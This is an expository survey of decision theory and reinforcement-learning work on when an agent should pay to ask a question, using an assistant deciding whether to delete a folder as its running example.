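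An agent cannot subtract a cost in money or minutes from a gain in bits. Dutta and colleagues give a rule for agents that count information, which is to ask if the information gain IG exceeds λc, where c is the cost of the query and λ is the gain required per unit of cost. They also give the ordinary rule, which compares the cost with the expected fall in losses, and show that the two coincide under a logarithmic score. For other decisions somebody has to choose λ, and no single value is right for every question. In the folder example, a bit from the owner with a perfect memory is worth about 17, a bit from the forgetful owner is worth about 31, and a bit about who made the folder is worth nothing. The partial backup cuts the value of the perfect answer to 1 but leaves its information gain at 0.29 bits.

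Many systems use a simpler rule, such as "ask when less than 90% confident". This looks as if it needs no exchange rate, but it contains one. Suppose every mistake costs L, the oracle is always right, and the agent's confidence in its choice is q. Acting now loses (1 − q)L on average and asking loses c, so the agent should ask when

q < 1 − c/L

A threshold of 90% is therefore correct if a query is exactly a tenth as bad as a mistake, and whoever chose the threshold has assumed this, probably without realizing it.

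The rule also goes wrong when some mistakes are worse than others. With a query cost of 4 and a perfect owner, the assistant should delete the folder without asking only if it is more than 96% sure that nobody wants it, but should leave it without asking if it is more than 60% sure that somebody does. A 90% threshold therefore causes two kinds of error. An assistant that is 95% sure that nobody wants the folder deletes it without asking, although asking would have a net value of 1. One that is 80% sure that somebody wants it asks, although the answer is worth only 2, less than the query cost. With the backup, the confidence needed to delete without asking falls from 96% to 80%, so even a pair of thresholds would have to change with the stakes. Confidence thresholds also don't account for whether the person available is likely to know the answer.

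### Paying for information with regret

An agent that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times can choose its exchange rate in a more principled way. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, consider an agent that repeatedly picks one of K actions, each of which provides a reward and some information. Let Δ be the expected regret of the next choice, that is, how much less it will earn than the best action would. Let g be the expected information gain about which action is best. *Information-directed sampling* picks actions at random, with the probabilities that minimise

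Ψ = Δ² / g

This ratio is the squared regret per unit of information. An action with a low reward can be a good choice if it is informative enough. Only information that can help identify the best action counts. The ratio implies an exchange rate of Δ/(2g) units of regret per unit of information, which the agent recalculates as it learns.

The reason for squaring the regret appears in the guarantee. If Ψ never exceeds some number, the regret at each step is at most √(Ψg). The gains over all steps cannot add up to more than H, the agent's initial entropy about which action is best. Over T steps, the total of the square roots is largest when the gains are equal, at H/T each, so the expected total regret is at most

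T × √(ΨH/T) = √(ΨHT)

Russo and Van Roy show that information-directed sampling keeps Ψ at or below K/2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ten actions equally likely to be best, total regret over 10,000 steps is at most about 340, or 0.034 per step.

One of their examples includes an action that resembles a query. One of K ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Another action never gives more than 1/2, but the size of its reward reveals which ordinary action is the good one. Two popular methods, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, try only actions that might be the best, so they never take the revealing one. With K = 100, they try the ordinary actions one after another and fail about 50 times on average before finding the good one. Ψ is about 0.2 for the revealing action and about 17 for an ordinary one, so information-directed sampling takes the revealing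 action once and then always chooses correctly.

In another example, a shop can show a customer any selection of products, and the customer picks their favourite. Showing everything is always best. But an algorithm that is rewarded for learning anything about the customer's preferences may hide the favourite to find out what comes second. Information-directed sampling doesn't hide it, because knowing the second choice cannot change what the shop should show. The method is designed for long series of decisions and ignores how many remain, so it would be a poor guide to whether to ask about one folder.

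### When one oracle is better for everybody

The value of an answer depends on the decision, but some oracles are better than others for any decision. Suppose a colleague repeats what the forgetful owner says, but reverses it one time in eight. The colleague is right 80% of the time. The owner's answer is always at least as valuable as the colleague's, because anyone who has it could reverse it one time in eight themselves.

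Statisticians call the colleague's answer a *garbling* of the owner's, meaning that somebody could produce it from the owner's answer by adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the state. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one oracle is at least as good as another for every decision maker if and only if the second oracle's answers are a garbling of the first's. Otherwise, the second is worth more for some decision.

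Most pairs of oracles fail this test. Suppose Ana always recognises a wanted folder, but also says "wanted" for 20% of unwanted ones. Ben never says "wanted" for an unwanted folder, but says "unwanted" for 20% of wanted ones. The chance that somebody wants the folder is 0.05, as before.

| | Information gain (bits) | Value if losing the folder costs 100 | Value if losing it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
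| Ana | 0.11 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 4.0 | 0 |

Ben provides nearly twice as much information as Ana and is the better person to ask when the loss is 100. When the loss is 1,000, the assistant would leave the folder alone if it asked no one. Ben's answer that "nobody wants it" is not reliable enough to change that decision, but the same answer from Ana is, because Ana never misses a wanted folder.

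When one oracle's answers are a garbling of another's, the original scores at least as high on every measure of the kind DeGroot describes, including information gain. But an oracle can have the higher information gain without the other's answers being a garbling of its own, as the example of Ana and Ben shows. Even an oracle that is at least as good for every decision is better only on average. In one of DeGroot's examples, a test settles the question one time in three and otherwise reveals nothing, while a crude summary of the same test always shifts the belief a little. The full test is at least as good for every decision, but two times in three only the person who sees the summary learns anything.

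## Can an answer do harm even when it is free?

When one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem fails, a free answer can have negative value, and an agent may even be better off paying not to hear it. Defenders of the theorem usually reply that such answers only look free, because asking has a hidden cost or changes the options. That reply works for only some of the known cases.

### When asking changes the situation

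Pruss (2026) imagines a bet that a car has more than 10 gallons of fuel in its tank. Reading the gauge means starting the engine, which burns fuel and makes the bet worse. If the tank holds only slightly more than 10 gallons, this can reduce the bet's value by more than the information adds. This is an example of *act-state dependence*, in which the probability of a state depends on what the agent does, and Good's theorem assumes that there is no such dependence.

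A question to a person can have the same effect. Suppose that asking about the folder reminds the owner that it exists, and so raises the chance that somebody wants it from 0.05 to 0.30. The owner is still right 90% of the time. The assistant will delete the folder if it hears "nobody wants it", so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3.3. Deleting without asking was worth 4.5, so asking loses 1.2 even at a query cost of zero. Once the assistant has asked, it should still use the reply, which raises the expected value from 0 to 3.3, because without a reply the best choice at 0.30 is to leave the folder.

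The remedy is to use two beliefs, one for each choice. If b′ is the agent's belief about the state given that it asks, the net value of the query is

Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ b′(s) P(o|s) U(a, s) − V₀ − c

where V₀ still uses the belief b that applies if the agent doesn't ask. Here the hidden-cost defence succeeds completely, because the formula shows where the cost is.

The defence of Good's theorem also succeeds when the agent values not knowing, though it takes a little more argument. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes somebody choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first find out who the villain is. Say the novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. Choosing now gives 10, and choosing after reading a plot summary gives 6. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, reply that reading a mystery when you know who did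 it is a different act from reading it when you don't. The summary removed the best option, so it was not free in Good's sense.

Schwarz finds a further problem: an agent will overvalue spoilers if it updates on the content of an answer but forgets that it will also know the answer. The reader's enjoyment depends on not knowing the villain, whoever the villain is. If the butler did it, the novel is still worth 10, and it drops to 3 only when the reader *knows* that the butler did it.

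### When other people react

In a game, the relevant "state" includes what the other players do, and they may act differently if they know the agent is informed. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* works through an example from Martin Osborne's textbook on game theory. Rosa picks a row and Carl picks a column, without seeing each other's choice. There are two equally likely states. The table shows the payoffs in one state, Rosa's first, with a specific value filled in for a number Osborne leaves open. In the other state, the Middle and Right columns change places.

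| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

If neither player knows the state, Carl should pick Left whichever row Rosa picks. Against Bottom, Left gives him 2, while Middle and Right each average 1.5. Rosa can work this out, so she picks Bottom and both get 2.

Now suppose Carl learns the state, and Rosa knows that he has. Carl will pick Right in the state shown and Middle in the other, because in each state that column gives him more than Left whatever Rosa does. Rosa would get 0 from Bottom, so she switches to Top, which gives her 1 and Carl 0.3. With other numbers Carl can get more than 0.3, but never more than 1.5. Both players are worse off because one of them received free and perfectly accurate information.

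In the proof of Good's theorem, an informed agent can always do what it would have done anyway. Carl can still pick Left, but Rosa has no reason to expect it, and if she did, he would gain by picking something else. So his freedom to ignore the information doesn't help him. He is worse off because Rosa knows he has it. If he could learn the state in secret, Rosa would still pick Bottom and he would get 3. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a summer-school lecture, attaches this condition of secrecy to the theorem.

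The same thing happens when one player moves before the other. According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), seeing the first player's move hurts the second player in any game where moving first is an advantage. For example, a firm may build a large factory to scare a rival out of the market. This works only if the rival finds out about the factory before making its own plans.

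In a sense this harm is a hidden cost, since Carl's learning changes what Rosa does, and the formula with two beliefs gives the right answer if b′ includes her reaction. But Carl has to solve the whole game to find b′, so calling the information costly does not help him foresee the harm.

### When the agent would use the answer badly

Wheeler reports that most theorists accept that information can have negative value in games, but think that free information can't harm a single decision maker when nobody else reacts. They are right about agents that maximise expected utility, assign a single probability to each state and choose in the ordinary way. Some philosophers and statisticians think a rational agent can depart from this standard, and free information can harm an agent that does, even though it leaves the outside world unchanged.

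One departure is to have *imprecise* beliefs, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele describe two urns that hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles in all. The agent doesn't know how the colors are divided between the urns. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the colors are divided, the chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1.

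Before deciding whether to bet, the agent may learn which urn the coin picked. If it is urn X, the proportion of black marbles could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. The same is true if it is urn Y. Statisticians call this *dilation*, because the range of probabilities gets wider whatever the answer is. An agent that follows the *maximin* rule, which compares options by their lowest expected utility, will refuse the bet once it learns the urn. It can foresee this, so it values its position at 0 if it learns the urn and at 1 if it doesn't, and it would pay any price below 1 to avoid learning. An agent with a single probability distribution that treats the two urns alike would take the bet either way, so it would value the answer at zero.

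The urns and the payoffs have not changed, so it is hard to find a hidden cost here. Bradley and Steele blame the maximin rule, and defend a more permissive one that excludes an option only if every distribution in the set ranks it below some other option. They also consider defining evidence as free only when an agent's own theory would not have it pay to avoid the evidence, and note that this would leave the principle empty. They reject this definition because they find Good's own definition of free evidence intuitive and applicable to many decision theories.

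Their argument treats the set of distributions as a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X. If she could make the later choice alone, she would want to learn the urn, bet on X and refuse on Y, which is worth 1.5 to her. But the committee might refuse on X and bet on Y, which is worth −0.5 to her. Since learning could turn out better or worse than not learning, the permissive rule allows both, even if not learning costs a little. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never forbids an agent to accept free evidence. This guarantee is much weaker than Good's, because the rule may still allow the agent to pay to avoid that evidence. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

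Another departure concerns risk. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, uses a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but D to C. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can produce both preferences, because A differs from B in exactly the way that C differs from D. Suppose these people are offered a free hint about whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, A is identical to C, and B to D. Someone who would then take the sure million has switched from A to B, and someone who would gamble has switched from D to C. So in at least one of the two choices, the only change the hint can make is to move them to the option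 they first rejected.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends preferences like these with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. In this theory, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as the better outcome. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p³, which shrinks the value of improvements that are far from certain.

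Such an agent can refuse free help with the folder. Suppose the chance that somebody wants it is 0.20, so that the assistant would leave it alone, for a value of 0. If it asks the forgetful owner and follows the reply, it has a 2% chance of losing 100, a 26% chance of 0 and a 72% chance of gaining 10. The risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.98³ × 100 + 0.72³ × 10 ≈ −2.1

so it prefers not to ask. It cannot simply ask and then leave the folder anyway. After "nobody wants it", the chance of a disaster is only 2.7%, and deleting has a risk-weighted value of about 1.3, so it would delete. An agent that maximises expected utility would value the same answer at 5.2.

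Critics object that someone could charge these agents money to withhold information. Ahmed and Salow list several replies, including that few people meet a bookmaker who knows their preferences so well. They also point out that inconclusive evidence can push a belief away from the truth. Under expected-utility theory, the benefits always outweigh this risk, but a person who gives risks extra weight need not agree. Ahmed and Salow take no side. The dispute is about how to value gambles, and finding a hidden fee for the hint would not resolve it.

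### Predictors and inexact answers

The most contested cases involve somebody who predicts the agent's choice. In *Newcomb's problem*, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. The expected value is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act causes. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

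Now the predictor offers a free look into the opaque box, and is just as accurate with people who get this offer. Skyrms argues that an evidential agent will decline. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because doing so gains $1,000, and being an agent that does this is evidence that the opaque box is empty. It therefore expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't. A causal agent takes both boxes anyway, so it loses nothing by looking. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory but holds in causal decision theory, as long as the answer gives the agent information only about the state of the world and does not change the value or probability of the consequences.

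Schwarz doubts even this. Suppose a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no reason to favour either, and has put $1 in that box. A friend who saw where the money went gives you a note naming the box, and the note is 90% reliable. If you choose without reading it, you get $1. If you read it, you will follow it and get $0.90 on average. The proof of Good's theorem goes wrong at V₀, the value of acting now. You don't know which box you would take, so each has an expected utility of $0.50, and the proof sets V₀ at $0.50. But choosing without the note is worth $1, because the psychologist put the money in the box you would take.

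In another of his cases, the agent can check whether it is raining by looking out of the window before it chooses between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks these equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she expected it to look and takes the black box, which from its earlier point of view is worth only $0.50. It switches boxes because its own act of looking is evidence about what they contain, whatever the weather. An evaluation that considers only the possible answers (rain or no rain) leaves out that evidence.

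Ahmed and Salow's other example, which needs no predictor, is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance only narrows the hand's position to the true one and the one on either side. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent now gives "even" a chance of two thirds, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is even, and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads the agent to make the wrong one of the two bets, on even or on odd. Without looking, it would have made neither.

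This agent could avoid the harm if it knew exactly what it had learned, because only a hand at 53 leaves those three possibilities, so it could work out where the hand was. Ahmed and Salow think an inexact glance doesn't provide that knowledge, but other philosophers disagree. The clock example also fails if the glance makes the agent confident enough in the middle position. The problem seems unlikely to arise for most queries, because an agent that receives a written reply can know exactly which words it received, even if it is unsure whether they are true.

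Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that neither of their own examples refutes. An agent should be willing to make its *action* depend on the answer, if it can do so for free and can choose the whole plan beforehand. The possible plans include ignoring the answer, so the best plan is at least as good as the best single action. The cautious assistant could commit itself to leaving the folder whatever the owner says, and the maximin agent to betting on either urn. A designer can sometimes build such a commitment into software. It would help Carl only if Rosa could see that it was binding, and it would not help a reader who already knows the ending.

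### Questions that give something away

These examples are all constructed, so they show that free answers can do harm but not how often they do. The games are probably the most practical warning for an agent that asks questions, because at least one other party sees the query.

Suppose a purchasing program isn't sure which of two parts fits a machine. Its best guess is right 80% of the time, and a wrong part costs 50, so a perfect answer saves it 10 on average. It could ask the supplier, but the supplier can tell from the question that the program doesn't know the product, and raises the price by 15. Asking therefore leaves the program 5 worse off on average, even though the question was free and the answer was true. It could avoid the loss by asking somebody else, or by agreeing on the price first.

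Knowing more than the other side can also be a disadvantage. Wheeler recalls George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers refuse to pay the price of a good car because they know that dealers can tell good cars from bad ones and they can't. Dealers respond by certifying their cars and offering warranties. In principle, it would also work if dealers knew as little about the cars as buyers do.

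An oracle with its own interests may also choose its answer to influence what the assistant does. Suppose a colleague wants the disk space and will say "nobody wants it" whatever the truth. If the assistant knows this, it can ignore the reply, and asking leaves it no worse off. Asking can do harm if the assistant mistakenly believes the colleague is honest and right 90% of the time. With a chance of 0.20 that somebody wants the folder, the assistant then expects to gain 5.2 by asking. But it will always hear "nobody wants it" and delete the folder, which gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, compared with 0 for leaving the folder alone.

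## How does the calculation change when the agent can ask at every step?

So far the agent has had one decision to make and one chance to ask before making it. Most agents have many decisions to make and many chances to ask. An answer can then help with later decisions as well as the next one, which makes asking more valuable. But the agent can also put off asking, which makes asking right now less attractive.

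### The query as one more action

Let V(b) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from belief b onwards, after paying for all the questions it will ask. At each step it can act or ask:

Act(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b, a) V(bᵃᵒ) ]

Ask(b) = −c + Σₒ P(o|b) V(bᵒ)

V(b) = max { Act(b), Ask(b) }

This is a *Bellman equation*. It defines the value of a belief in terms of the values of the beliefs that can follow it.

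In the first line, r(b, a) is the immediate reward that the agent expects from action a. After acting, the agent may notice something without asking, such as a wall or an angry email. P(o|b, a) is the chance that it notices o, and bᵃᵒ is its belief afterwards. The discount factor γ applies because a step has passed. In the second line, the agent loses c, receives answer o with probability P(o|b), and continues from the updated belief bᵒ. This line has no reward or discount because the query changes nothing in the world and takes no time. If the answer takes a step to arrive, the agent must also apply γ here and account for what happens in the meantime. If there are several possible questions, each has its own Ask line.

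The agent should ask when Ask(b) is greater than Act(b). Unlike in the rule for a single decision, V(bᵒ) includes every later decision that the answer could improve, and Act(b) also contains V, so the alternative to asking now includes asking later. An agent that compares asking now with never asking will often ask too soon.

The equation also handles a limit on the number of questions. If the agent has k questions left, V depends on k as well as b, and asking one reduces the value of continuing from bᵒ by V(bᵒ, k) − V(bᵒ, k − 1). This reduction acts as the query cost c, but it varies with bᵒ and k.

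### Many decisions, one answer

Suppose the assistant has to deal with N folders from the same finished project. There is a 0.05 chance that somebody wants all of them; otherwise, nobody wants any. Nobody will notice a deletion until the job is over, so the assistant gets no feedback as it works. The payoffs for each folder are the same as before, and a perfect answer costs 20.

| Folders left | Delete all without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
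|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 8.5 | −5 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The answer is worth 5 per folder, or 5N for N folders, so the assistant should ask if it has five folders left but not if it has three. An assistant that considered only the next folder would compare 5 with the query cost of 20 every time and never ask. With 100 folders, it would lose 480 by not asking.

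If asking is worthwhile at all here, the assistant should ask at the start. With ten folders, asking after the first deletion gives 70 instead of 75, because the answer comes too late for one folder.

The calculation changes if the owner complains immediately when the assistant deletes something they want. The assistant can then delete one folder and see whether the owner complains, which gives 4.5 for that folder and 9.5 for each of the others. Asking first gives 9.5 for every folder, minus c, so it is better by 5 − c, however many folders there are. If c is 20, the assistant shouldn't ask, even with a thousand folders, provided that losing one wanted folder is no worse than −100.

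The answer also loses value if the facts change. Suppose that after each folder there is a 10% chance that the project's status changes, and that the new status is independent of the old one, again with a 0.05 chance that somebody wants the folders. An answer is worth 5 for the first folder, about 4.5 for the second and 4.0 for the third. After 30 folders it is too old to affect any decision. In total it is worth about 43, however many folders remain, so in a long job the assistant will need to ask again from time to time. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about learning agents. An agent that measures how rewarding its actions are can eventually stop, because its estimates become accurate, but one that measures a changing state may have to keep doing so even if it knows exactly how the world works.

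### Decisions that may never arise

Now suppose there is one folder, and the assistant must decide about it only if the disk fills up, which has a 30% chance of happening. A perfect answer costs 1 and is worth 5 if the disk fills up. If the assistant asks today, the answer is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, for a net gain of 0.5 over never asking. If it waits and asks only when the disk fills up, the net gain is 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2. Waiting is better because 70% of the time the assistant avoids the cost of asking.

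Waiting is risky if the owner might be unavailable later. If the chance of reaching them when the disk fills up is q, waiting gains only 1.2q. The assistant should therefore ask today if q is below about 42%.

These examples have only a few possible beliefs, so they can be solved by hand. For larger problems, researchers have looked for special cases that are easier to solve. The most popular one assumes an oracle that reveals the whole state.

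### Buying a look at the state

*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) studies an agent that can observe its state only by consulting an oracle. At each step, the agent either acts or takes a fixed penalty to learn its exact state. The paper's heuristic, JIV, first solves the underlying MDP, in which the agent always sees the state, then uses the resulting values to compare consulting the oracle with acting. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso used JIV to solve a problem with hundreds of thousands of combinations of states and actions.

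The values from the MDP are too optimistic because they leave out the cost of any further questions. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2008), in *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs*, acknowledge that JIV rarely finds the best policy. They add a search that looks several steps ahead before using the MDP's values. A deeper search takes more computation but can make the loss as small as desired.

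These methods assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, the action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP (ACNO-MDP), the agent chooses an action at every step and also chooses whether to observe the exact state, at a cost. Otherwise it sees nothing. One of the paper's examples is an intensive care unit, where doctors must decide both how to treat a patient and whether to order another blood test.

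Nam and colleagues' Observe-then-Plan algorithm requests an observation at every step during an initial period and uses the results to estimate how actions change the state and what rewards they bring. A standard POMDP planner then uses these estimates to decide when further observations are worth their cost. Nam and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The bound includes the fifth power of the number of states, so its practical value is limited. Learning is much harder in a general POMDP, where the agent can never be certain which states it visited.

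Planning is still slow in this approach. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) speeds it up by separating the two choices. The agent first picks an action as if it will see every later state at no cost, then decides whether to observe the state that the action leads to, at cost c. Suppose the action will lead to one of two states, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and each state calls for a different next action, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent earns 0.8 on average if it doesn't observe the state and 1 − c if it does, so it should observe if c is at most 0.2.

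The heuristic can lose at most Σₜ γᵗc compared with the best policy. This sum is the discounted cost of asking for a view at every step. An agent that always asked would act exactly as well as one that sees everything for free, so its return would be lower only by that cost. No policy can do better than seeing everything for free, and Krale and colleagues show that the heuristic does at least as well as always asking. With c = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the loss is at most 1.

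They also found a flaw in an earlier algorithm, AMRL-Q, which learns one estimate for acting and looking and another for acting without looking. It updates both with the same reward and the same next state, but subtracts c, the penalty for looking, from the first. Looking therefore always appears worse by exactly c, so the algorithm always eventually stops looking. It cannot learn that looking leads to better decisions later.

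An agent that chooses its action first can choose badly, because the best action may depend on how much looking it will require. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes, and each look at its surroundings subtracts 3 points from its score. Route A earns 10 points but has two forks, and a wrong turn at either earns nothing. Route B earns 9 and has one such fork. Route C earns 5 and has none. At each fork, both turns are equally likely to be right.

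| Route | Sees everything for free | Never sees anything | Can look for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that can look at a cost should take B, even though B isn't the best route in either of the other cases. Act-Then-Measure would take A and end up with 4 instead of 6. *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that such cases exist and gives an algorithm, AEMS-SR, that can handle them. The agent in that paper knows the rules of its world, gets imperfect observations at no cost, and may request the exact state before each action.

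Requests make an ordinary search very large because each one adds a branch to the tree of possible futures for every state it might reveal. But immediately after a request the agent is certain of the state, so there are only as many possible beliefs at that point as there are states. AEMS-SR stores each of these beliefs once and reuses it wherever it comes up. This turns the tree into a graph, and the planner repeatedly expands the part that seems to contribute most to the remaining error. Avalos and colleagues prove that, given enough time, AEMS-SR gets arbitrarily close to the best policy.

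In one test, a robot fetches packages from three corridors and earns 1 for each delivery. With half a second to plan each step, AEMS-SR earned 2.49 on average, while the two older planners earned 0.98 and 0.97 because they sent the robot straight out of the room. AEMS-SR also examined about a hundred times as many beliefs as the better of the two. With seven corridors, it too sent the robot out and earned 0.94. When the researchers let it improve its estimates as it went along, it earned 2.14. Timing also matters in this test, because new packages may sit in a waiting area before they go to a corridor, and a robot that asks too early has to ask again.

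Newer models relax the assumption that observing affects only what the agent knows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), each action has its own probability of revealing the state. This covers both unreliable sensors and observations that have a cost, and includes ACNO-MDPs as a special case. Gao and colleagues let observing change later states. They split the advantage of observing into the improvement in the current decision, which is never negative, and the effect on the future, which may be negative. Their learning algorithm tracks uncertainty about both the state and the rules of the world.

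The algorithm was tested on simulations of 42 users of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Each day it could send a survey about the user's commitment to being active, and could then suggest a walk. Too many surveys could make users less engaged. When surveys did no harm, an agent that sent one every day did best. When they did some harm, sometimes the agent that never sent any did best, and sometimes the one that learned when to send them did. Learning when to ask helped most when the right suggestion depended strongly on the user's commitment, and less when the agent could do well without knowing it.

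### Why exact answers are out of reach

Choosing the best series of questions is usually intractable, even without actions that change the world. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5 and has a 1/8 chance of being at the first site, silver is worth 3 and has a 1/2 chance at the second, and copper is worth 2 and has a 1/2 chance at the third. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five hours for tests. The silver test takes three hours, and the gold and copper tests take two each. All are perfect except the gold test, which is right 14 times out of 15.

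The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold, because only finding gold could change what it digs for. If there isn't, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging for silver without any tests. The best second test depends on the first result, so the robot has to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of tests.

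Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even finding the best first test is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. This is true even if each option has at most one test, with two possible results. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world is also NP-hard under a natural restriction, and harder without it.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, found an exception when the unknowns form a chain. Each unknown then depends directly only on its neighbours, like the temperature in a room from one hour to the next. Observing the temperature at noon makes the morning and afternoon independent, so an algorithm can solve each part separately and combine the results. In a reasonable time, it can find the best set of observations, or the best plan for choosing each observation based on earlier results.

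This stops working for slightly more complicated structures. Most calculations that are easy on chains are also easy on *polytrees*, networks in which at most one path connects any two unknowns, but choosing the best observations is not. Krause and Guestrin prove that it belongs to a class of problems that most experts believe are much harder than NP-complete ones. Computing the value of a given set of observations can also be intractable, even if they are independent clues to a single hidden cause. Twenty yes-or-no clues have about a million possible combinations of answers, and each may call for a different decision.

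### How the myopic rule fails

Because of this difficulty, most systems use a *myopic rule*. They value each question as if the agent had to act right after the answer and could not ask again. This replaces V(bᵒ) in the Ask line with the value of continuing without further questions. The rule is much easier to compute, but it can make an agent stop asking too soon.

Suppose two folders, one wanted and one unwanted, originally had the right names, and the assistant is considering the one that now has the unwanted folder's name. Ana and Ben may each have swapped the names, independently and with probability one half. The folder is wanted if exactly one of them did. Asking either of them costs 1.

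The chance that the folder is wanted is 0.5, so an assistant that doesn't ask leaves it alone. The chance stays at 0.5 whether Ana says she swapped the names or says she didn't, because it still depends on Ben's answer. Her answer alone is worth 0, and so is Ben's. Together the answers show whether the folder is wanted, which is worth 5, or 3 after subtracting 1 for each question. The myopic rule gives each question a net value of −1, so an assistant that follows it asks neither. The Bellman equation gives the right result because it includes the value of being able to ask Ben after Ana answers.

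*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) notes that the myopic rule contradicts itself, because it assumes that each question is the last but considers another after every answer. The paper also cites some evidence in the rule's favour from a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, where using the rule did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

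Cases as neat as Ana and Ben's are probably rare, but less extreme versions are common. At a chance of 0.5, for example, one reply from the forgetful owner was worth nothing, but two independent replies of the same quality were worth 3.55. If colleagues are right only 70% of the time, the agent needs three replies of "nobody wants it" to justify deleting the folder, and the three together are worth about 0.37.

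Radner and Stiglitz observed that a little information may be worth almost nothing, which leads to the same problem. If an agent can adjust its action gradually, an answer that shifts its belief slightly also shifts its action slightly, and the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. An answer that moves the belief a tenth as far is worth about a hundredth as much. If the cost falls only to a tenth, small questions may not be worth asking even when a large one is. An agent that judges each small question separately may therefore never start asking. This doesn't apply if the agent is already indifferent between two actions, because even a weak hint can then decide between them.

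The myopic rule can also make an agent ask too much. In the example of the disk that may fill up, the agent would ask today because the rule compares asking now only with never asking.

### Looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is to consider two or three questions at a time. Looking two questions ahead is enough for Ana and Ben, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are 20 possibilities for the first question and its answer, 360 for two questions, and nearly a million for five.

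*A POMDP Approximation Algorithm That Anticipates the Need to Observe* (2000) combines a two-step search with the simplifying assumption that the agent will see the whole state at every other step. This lets the planner choose to look now because of a decision it will face later. For example, a robot may need to check its position as it passes a landmark because there will be no landmark at the dangerous junction further on.

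A planner can also look further ahead by ignoring observations that matter little. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) use the value of information to decide when the planner should consider an observation. In their setting, observations are free, but considering every possible one takes computing time. At each belief, their framework compares the value of planning with the next observation to the value of planning without it. If the observation adds less than a fraction κ of the value, the planner ignores it and uses the time saved to look further ahead.

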